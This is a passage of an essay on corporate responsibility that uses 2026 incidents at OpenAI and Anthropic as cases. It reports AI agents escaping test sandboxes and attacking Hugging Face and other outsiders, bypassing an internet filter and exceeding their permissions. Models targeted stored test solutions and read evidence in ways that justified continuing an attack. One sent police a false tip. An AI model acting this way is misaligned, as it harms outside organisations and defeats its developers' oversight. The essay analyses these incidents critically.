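The first pause followed the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, on 3 September.

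The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

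Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it had permission to do. The fault resembles the one in the hypothetical release case. In late October, thezvi was anticipating a version 6.2, so OpenAI may have moved on to a successor.

OpenAI's most relevant formal commitment is its agreement with two attorneys general that its directors must consider only the company's mission on questions of safety. Its decisions fit that rule and delayed work on its most capable models. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits or harsher laws, and few businesses want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. Because safety and commercial interest partly coincided, these episodes are weaker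 evidence that OpenAI will keep a commitment that goes against its interests.

The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. OpenAI's August repairs may have been too narrow, or it may have noticed the incident because it was watching its agents more closely. The condition for ending the second pause is also weak, as Karnofsky would recognise, because a company that can't resume training until it feels confident has a strong incentive to feel confident.

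| Episode | Commitment | Opposing pressure | Who decided | Reason given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge, February 2026 | No dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Rivals that would not pause | Anthropic's leaders, with board approval | A lone pause could make the world less safe | Conditional promises, roadmaps and risk reports |
| Pentagon dispute, from March 2026 | No fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance | A $200 million contract and exclusion from Pentagon work | Anthropic, in negotiations | The Pentagon's terms lacked these limits | Limits kept; one court win, one loss, rehearing sought |
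| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Only the mission counts on safety questions | Delays to its most capable models | OpenAI | Agents had acted outside their limits | First pause ended; second to last until safeguards improve |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The same rule | Loss of a planned October release | OpenAI | The model exceeded its permissions in tests | Public release shelved |

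### Scoring many companies at once

Episodes that reach the news may not be typical. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, more systematically scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

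These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret security would score low. They also don't measure what a company gave up to do what it had promised. OpenAI earned its high score about a year before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The study is good evidence that companies treat their voluntary commitments very unevenly, but it can't show which of them would keep a commitment under pressure.

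### Two lists of what Anthropic has done

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, asked in effect what kind of company Anthropic is. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Calvin's nine examples. Four concern the company's push to build more powerful AI: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its statement that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Two concern its safety rules: the February policy change and a second, weaker framework with no binding provisions on the models Anthropic uses internally.

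Calvin's remaining examples concern what Anthropic has told others. It wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from that letter. After the White House safety accord, it said "you can't do safety from second place". It also gave lawmakers a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law.

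Amodei argued that Anthropic's costly choices over the past year "far outweigh the list you've made". Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and he said it had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had aggressively filtered its models' answers on biology, delayed its Mythos model and fought the Pentagon. It had supported export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China. It had published extensive safety reports and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

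He described the first four of Calvin's examples as ordinary business that predated his call to slow the frontier. He defended the changes to the safety rules as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better, and took responsibility for them.

His comparison is hard to check because nobody has a common measure for a delayed model and a weak bill. Some of his examples may also have served the company. Export controls cost Anthropic sales but hold back Chinese competitors, and strict filters protect it from the scandal of a customer building a weapon. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were expensive and rejects the idea that they were "nefarious schemes", but he thinks legitimate considerations other than safety forced Anthropic's decisions in several cases.

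Even if Amodei is right about the total, good deeds don't cancel a broken promise. A man who gives to charity still has to repay what he borrowed from his sister. Amodei's list bears on whether Anthropic cares about safety, which is only part of what Calvin asked.

Amodei also explained both lists as parts of the strategy Anthropic has always had, a "race to the top" in which a company at the frontier shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises standards for everyone. On this account, the chips and computing deals keep Anthropic at the frontier, and the safety measures are what it wants other companies to copy. A company that really reasons this way has a unified aim. But almost anything that makes Anthropic stronger can be described as helping it lead the race, so outsiders can learn little from the strategy unless Anthropic says what it would refuse to do to stay in front. It has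 partly done so with the two limits it put to the Pentagon.

### What Anthropic tells different audiences

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI developers to coordinate on slowing down. The prospectus that Anthropic filed the next month was less urgent in tone. As thezvi reads it, the company tells investors that it will admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. That is close to the reasoning behind the February policy change. Anthropic has therefore told safety advocates and investors much the same thing about whether it would slow down alone.

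Anthropic is less consistent about the danger. thezvi finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly presents controlling AI as an ordinary technical problem. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had written in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". An employee's post isn't an official statement, and a prospectus has a different purpose from a warning. But an investor who read only the prospectus might be surprised by how worried some of the company's senior staff are.

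The company's statements about self-improving AI are also hard to compare. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. thezvi says the filing presents this process as the core of a business that would lose to rivals without it. On 25 November Amodei acknowledged that "we may want limits" on self-improvement and said Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. These statements are compatible, because Claude can write most of the code while people remain in charge. But Amodei didn't say where the limit should be, so no business plan could be shown to conflict with it.

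The draft bill is the clearest case of a gap between audiences. Anthropic had been circulating it among a few congressional offices before *Politico* published it on 16 October. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

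Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He also calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Under the threshold in Anthropic's bill, the regulator in the hypothetical release case could probably do nothing about a fault that merely exposed an insurer's clients to fraud.

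Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a kinder reader, Charlie Bullock, who thought Anthropic deserved some credit for a "pretty reasonable" bill that improved on the FRONTIER Act's rules for auditors. Bullock also suggested a respectable reason for the bill's weak emergency powers, since a president could abuse strong ones against an AI company he disliked. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gave it grounds for that fear. But if that was its reason, Anthropic should have said so, because it wants others to rely on it.

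Anthropic's explanations changed over the following days. A spokesperson first told *Politico* that the bill represented proposals the company had been making since June and called them "sensible policies". Then Anthony Cimino, the head of its federal affairs team, said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He also said Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). By 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei later accepted part of the blame.

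Cimino's explanation is plausible, since Amodei's essay was only about a month old. It also suggests that Anthropic's policy team was still offering Congress the company's position from the summer after its chief executive had publicly changed his. That looks more like poor coordination than a plan to deceive, and one would expect a unified company to correct it. But Anthropic announced the correction only after critics had read the draft and objected. Björnsson and Hess would want to know whether Anthropic would have strengthened the bill if nobody had leaked it.

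## Who is answerable when a divided AI company does wrong

A company can also do harm that nobody in it chose. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into computer systems. It intended them to stay inside a test environment, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit, and five days later OpenAI confirmed that the attack had come from its test. OpenAI said its model had targeted Hugging Face because it stores solutions to the test.

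Some people at OpenAI had seen a warning sign. OpenAI admitted that in late May an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation but nobody escalated the matter, according to a letter by the congressman Greg Casar (2026) about similar incidents at Anthropic. Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* adds that lawmakers cited an earlier Reuters report that OpenAI had run some tests with monitoring systems disconnected.

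### Who answers for the attack

On French's account, the attack was not OpenAI's act, because no vote or policy authorised it. It resembles the oil spill that a foreign mole might have caused at BP. But OpenAI decided to run the test and chose the barriers and monitoring. French, List and Pettit can therefore hold the company answerable for testing dangerous agents carelessly, and directors or engineers answerable for their parts in that. OpenAI can't easily plead ignorance, since List requires only that an agent had reasonable access to the relevant information, and one of OpenAI's teams had seen the models misbehave.

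A company that doesn't change after causing harm might become answerable for more than carelessness. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, cite French's argument that if a company does not adjust its conduct after a harm, others may reasonably treat the harm as intentional. OpenAI did adjust its conduct, quarantining the research model at the centre of the incident and later pausing some of its training. A second attack with the same cause would be harder to excuse.

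Rovane would ask whether anybody at OpenAI had the job of connecting what one team saw in May with what another was planning for July. If somebody had that job and failed at it, the company fell short of a standard it had accepted and is to blame. If nobody did, there may have been no company-wide agent on this question. The teams would then answer for their own conduct, and the directors for never having given anyone the job. OpenAI has admitted that nobody escalated the matter, but that could be true in either case.

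Individualists such as Velasquez and Strudler would look for the people who did wrong. A manager who knew what happened in May and approved the July test anyway would be plainly to blame. An engineer who overlooked one flaw in the test environment would be much less to blame, perhaps not at all. If Velasquez is right, there is nobody else to blame once we have considered everyone involved.

Cyert and March's theory explains how companies behave. It doesn't assign blame, but it does suggest where to look for it. One person may have wanted faster tests and another better monitoring, and the conditions of the July test may reflect which of them had more power. The people who struck such a bargain could be to blame for it. But the company could not have betrayed its own aims, because on this view it had no settled ones.

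An investigation could establish who was supposed to report what, which is the factual question that matters to Rovane. But the individualists could accept every finding and still deny that OpenAI itself was to blame.

### When everyone has an excuse

Suppose the investigation finds that the team in May saw something odd but did not know what the July test would involve, that the people who ran the July test had not heard what the May team saw, and that the engineer who built the environment made a mistake that good engineers sometimes make. If only people can be to blame, there is very little blame to assign for a serious break-in. Philosophers call this shortfall a responsibility gap.

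Pettit argues in *Responsibility Incorporated* that a company can meet his three conditions for responsibility (a significant choice, the ability to judge the options, and control) while its members have excuses that the company lacks. The May team can say that it didn't know about July, and the July team that it didn't know about May. OpenAI can't offer either excuse, because it was responsible for how its teams shared what they knew. This argument doesn't require anyone to measure the harm, unlike a cruder version that assumes blame must match harm. List's example of an unforeseeable stampede shows that assumption to be false.

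Philosophers disagree about which disasters show such a gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, reports a doubt that the *Herald of Free Enterprise* is a good example, since standard cases involve groups with a clear organisational structure. But crashes are central to several prominent works on the subject, including one that discusses the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand plane into Mount Erebus. Airline staff had corrected the route's coordinates without telling the crew, and all 257 people on board died. As in the imagined findings about OpenAI, people in one part of the company knew something that people in another part needed to know.

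An individualist can look further back in time for who is responsible. Somebody decided how warnings are shared inside OpenAI, or had the power to decide and never did. A director who had heard that teams weren't sharing warnings and did nothing has no excuse. This search will close some gaps in responsibility and narrow others.

Any remaining gap shows what we lose if the company isn't fit to bear blame, but it doesn't prove that the company is fit, as Bhargava and Velasquez's museum example showed.

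### Whether blaming the company protects the people in it

The opposite worry is that blaming the company lets the people responsible avoid consequences. A company can pay a fine with its investors' money while the executive who skipped a check to save a week keeps her job and her shares. If the company apologises in general terms, the public may never learn her name.

In principle, the company and the executive can both be to blame, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to divide between them. If two men steal a piano together, neither is less guilty because the other helped. The company and the executive may also have done different things wrong. The company may have had no rule for passing on warnings, while the executive may have known about a warning and kept it to herself.

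In practice, pursuing the company can compete with pursuing the individuals inside it, since investigators have limited time and a settlement with the company can end their interest in a case. In 2015 the US Justice Department tried to prevent this by using the company's liability to reach those individuals. Under a policy that became known as the Yates memo, a company under investigation could get credit for cooperating only if it handed over all the relevant facts about the individuals involved.

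A question put to a company can also help identify who is responsible. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs from its tests and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". If Anthropic names someone, that person can be questioned, and if nobody was responsible, the fault lies in how the company organised its tests, which its leaders have to explain. Asking the company first therefore need not shield anyone, provided that somebody insists on an answer.

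### Blame as a useful bluff

All this assumes that we must know what kind of agent a company is before we blame it. But Leffler, in *Zombies Incorporated*, thinks there can be practical reasons to blame a company even if it isn't fit for blame.

Leffler argues that companies are not "standard agents", meaning agents with the same type of psychology and mental states as human beings. We owe standard agents an important kind of moral concern that we don't owe companies. For example, nobody has to rescue a toothpaste firm that is failing because its toothpaste tastes bad. Leffler explains the difference by arguing that companies have no experiences and so only mimic agents, like the zombies philosophers imagine, which behave like people but feel nothing.

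This conclusion is weaker than it may sound. Leffler says his argument leaves the moral agency of companies "mostly untouched", because a company might have working substitutes for the abilities that blame requires, though he adds that real companies may well lack them. Even so, we can blame a company "bluffingly", as a parent may tell a small child that she is responsible for eating a sweet she could not resist, in the hope that she will do better next time.

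On this view, Hugging Face needn't find out how unified OpenAI was in May. If enough people blame OpenAI, its managers have a reason to set up an office to study and correct such failures. The company would then come closer to being the moral agent that people had pretended it was.

Unlike a child whose parent is bluffing, a company's lawyers might recognize the bluff. It could still work, since bad publicity is costly whether or not anyone believes the company deserves it. A more serious problem is that usefulness is a poor guide to whom we should blame. It might be more useful to blame the chief executive, or to blame OpenAI for something it didn't do. Leffler also thinks we need not treat companies fairly when we punish them. But an excessive fine could put thousands of employees out of work, and unlike the company, they have experiences.

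Morrison and colleagues would deny that the bluffer is blaming anyone. They follow the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who holds that good effects are the wrong kind of reason for resentment. Someone who acts resentful because it will be useful is managing the other party rather than holding it responsible.

### Whether a company can answer a complaint

Morrison and colleagues start from what happens when people complain. In April 2017 the doctor David Dao was seriously injured when he was dragged off a United Airlines flight. The airline at first tried to blame him, which made people angrier. Their added anger makes sense only if they expected the airline to be able to listen and reply.

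This is a "second-personal" account, because it concerns what one party can demand of another when addressing it as "you". On this account, a company is a moral agent if outsiders can meaningfully resent it, can start a dialogue by expressing that resentment, and can get it to acknowledge their authority to make demands. Morrison and colleagues do not claim that any real company meets these conditions.

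The condition about authority is the most demanding. Suppose a man stops harassing a colleague because he decides that harassment is bad in general. He has done the right thing, but he hasn't yet recognised that the colleague herself had a claim on him. Similarly, OpenAI would fail to recognise Hugging Face's claim if it offered compensation only because a lawsuit would cost more.

Morrison and colleagues imagine a charity, ImpactCo, that runs good schools and learns that a staff member has abused pupils. It weighs justice for the children against the donations it would lose, and covers up the abuse. ImpactCo can reason about its goals and stick to a decision, so it would count as a moral agent if moral agency required only those abilities. Morrison and colleagues say it is not one, because its culture lets it see the children only as a threat to its mission.

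People also need a channel for their complaints, such as a web form, a newspaper or a court. Everyone must have access to at least one, if only through a representative, and the company must have a procedure for taking the complaints into account. Hiring somebody to read angry posts isn't enough if she has no duty to pass them on to the people who make decisions.

People can't hold a company to account for a wrong they haven't discovered, so a company whose AI products can harm strangers without their noticing has to tell them. Two of the three organisations that Claude models attacked didn't know until Anthropic told them, SAN reports. The Philadelphia police learned only in October that another Claude model had sent them a false tip in July about an unsolved murder. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic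 reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

When someone complains, the company must deliberate by combining its members' judgements of how its conduct looks to that person. If it concludes that its conduct was justified, someone with formal authority to speak for it must explain why. If not, it must admit the fault, make amends and bind itself to act differently.

Critics such as Shoemaker reply that without felt remorse nobody can be sure an apology is sincere. Morrison and colleagues answer that we have no direct access to other people's minds either, and that in both cases we rely on credible signals. A company can give such signals by making amends and changing its policy.

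This account does not entirely avoid the dispute about how members' judgements add up to a company's, though it seems to, because Morrison and colleagues accept that a company that meets their conditions must also be able to reason for itself and act on the result. A badly divided company could receive Hugging Face's complaint through its press office and apologise through its chief executive while its testers carried on as before. It would fail because it could not bind itself. So the company must be unified enough to deal with the subject of the complaint.

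### An admission and a letter

In October 2026 OpenAI admitted to an Australian parliamentary hearing that its response to a breach had been "not good enough". A parliament is the kind of public channel this account requires, and a witness sent there by a company to answer questions has authority to speak for it. Unlike United, OpenAI accepted fault without trying to shift it to anyone else. The admission also compares well with OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, which the security expert Marcus Hutchins described to SAN as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

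Admitting the fault is not enough, though. OpenAI would also have to make amends for the poor response and change whatever procedure produced it. A witness may have the authority to admit a fault on the company's behalf but not to promise a new budget or reporting rule. In that case, someone who can make those changes has to follow up on her admission.

Anthropic's letter to Congress is a more complicated case. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins that had happened during tests and explained that a misconfiguration had left its models connected to the internet. Twenty-two lawmakers asked the company on 10 August to account for itself, and it replied two weeks later. Mowshowitz quotes the sentence Anthropic came to regret, which attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals".

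One week after the letter, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the company's in-depth analysis as still under way. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes the company's admission that "our models aren't perfectly aligned". Casar was also dissatisfied with the letter because, he said, Anthropic had left questions unanswered, including how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised limits.

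The later analysis contradicted the letter. Anthropic found that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers re-ran parts of the worst incident with stronger hints that the model was on the real internet, it still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Casar had also asked whether the three incidents were the only ones, and Anthropic reported a fourth, from January.

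Anthropic did much better on the second-personal test with this analysis than with its letter. It explained what had gone wrong and admitted its mistake. It also tightened its monitoring, set new requirements for outside testers and gave METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. Its conduct so far doesn't show whether it did this because Congress and the affected organisations had a right to an answer or because its first answer had become embarrassing.

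The letter committed Anthropic because it was sent in the company's name, in reply to questions addressed to its chief executive. An authorised spokesperson can make it true that a company intends to do something, as Pettit argued, but not that a model behaved innocently. Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher in a good position to know, said publicly that the statement was a mistake and not the company's best understanding. But he couldn't withdraw the company's letter to Congress by posting about it. Amodei could, and he later agreed that Anthropic should have handled the matter better. A company that wants others to trust its letters should have the people who know the facts read them before they go out.

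### How the law makes one defendant of a divided company

Courts need to treat even a divided company as a single defendant, and they have several rules for doing so. In American federal law, a company is liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of her job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule, which the Supreme Court accepted in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), can apply even if she disobeyed her instructions. But an AI agent isn't an employee, so a prosecutor using this rule against OpenAI would need to find a person who had committed a crime.

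English courts traditionally looked for a guilty person senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will". The manslaughter case against the company that operated the *Herald of Free Enterprise* collapsed in 1990 because the prosecution could not prove such a person guilty. Under a 2007 act, a company is now guilty of manslaughter if a gross failure in how it ran its activities causes a death and its senior managers played a substantial part in that failure. Since 2023, a company has also been liable for economic crimes that its senior managers commit while acting within their authority.

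*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) went further. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer took out more than that by presenting several smaller cheques together, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury to add together what all the employees knew, so if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank counted as knowing the whole rule. The appeals court upheld the conviction.

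By this reasoning, OpenAI may have known in July that its test was dangerous, because one team knew how the models had behaved in May and another knew what the test would require them to do. But if one man knows that there is petrol in the shed, and another knows that Bob smokes there, neither knows that Bob is in danger. In 2010, in a case about false claims for government money, another federal appeals court refused to let the government prove that a company had acted knowingly by combining what different employees innocently knew. Pooling employees' knowledge is easier to defend as a way of penalising companies that keep them ignorant. The court in the bank's case also pointed to evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty.

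These rules can produce different results for the same company on the same facts. If legal liability proved moral agency, OpenAI could be a moral agent in Boston but not in London. Courts also let people sue a ship to recover a debt, and no one takes this to show that the ship did wrong. Lawmakers choose such rules to deter harm and compensate victims, which they can do without deciding what a company is. Morrison and colleagues, who take corporate moral agency seriously, likewise hold that criminal sanctions against companies don't depend on it.

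### Employees who disagree and stay

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models. He resigned because he thought AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Many people who share his worries stay. What they are to blame for depends on what they know and what they do in their jobs.

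At the least, an employee who sees a danger should tell somebody who can act on it, and a remark in a group chat probably isn't enough. Someone on the May team who suspected that the models' behaviour mattered could have put the concern in writing, asked for a reply, and gone to someone else if none came. Morrison and colleagues count employees among the people whose complaints a company must be able to hear, and want companies to make whistleblowing easier. A company that gives employees no safe way to raise concerns makes their silence more excusable and has less excuse for its own ignorance.

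She also shouldn't use her skills to make the company look safer than it is. This matters most for people who write what the public reads. Robinson led the writing of the report on GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz thinks it contained plenty of evidence that things were badly wrong, so it seems possible to do that job honestly while disagreeing with one's employer. If a manager orders her to do something seriously wrong, she should refuse openly, because quiet sabotage leaves her colleagues relying on work she hasn't done.

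It is harder to demand that an employee go public, because she can lose her career or her visa. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the week that Robinson resigned may have frightened others, whatever the three had done. It seems reasonable to expect an employee to go public only when the danger is grave and she has already raised it with the people inside the company who could stop it.

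A dissenter may also have to help put things right. Citizens who opposed a war still pay taxes towards the reparations, although they did nothing wrong. Similarly, an engineer who argued against the July test is not to blame for the attack on Hugging Face. But if she still works at OpenAI, she may have to spend some weeks helping repair the damage, because the company can make amends only through the people who work there. She could fairly ask the colleagues who ignored her to do most of the work.
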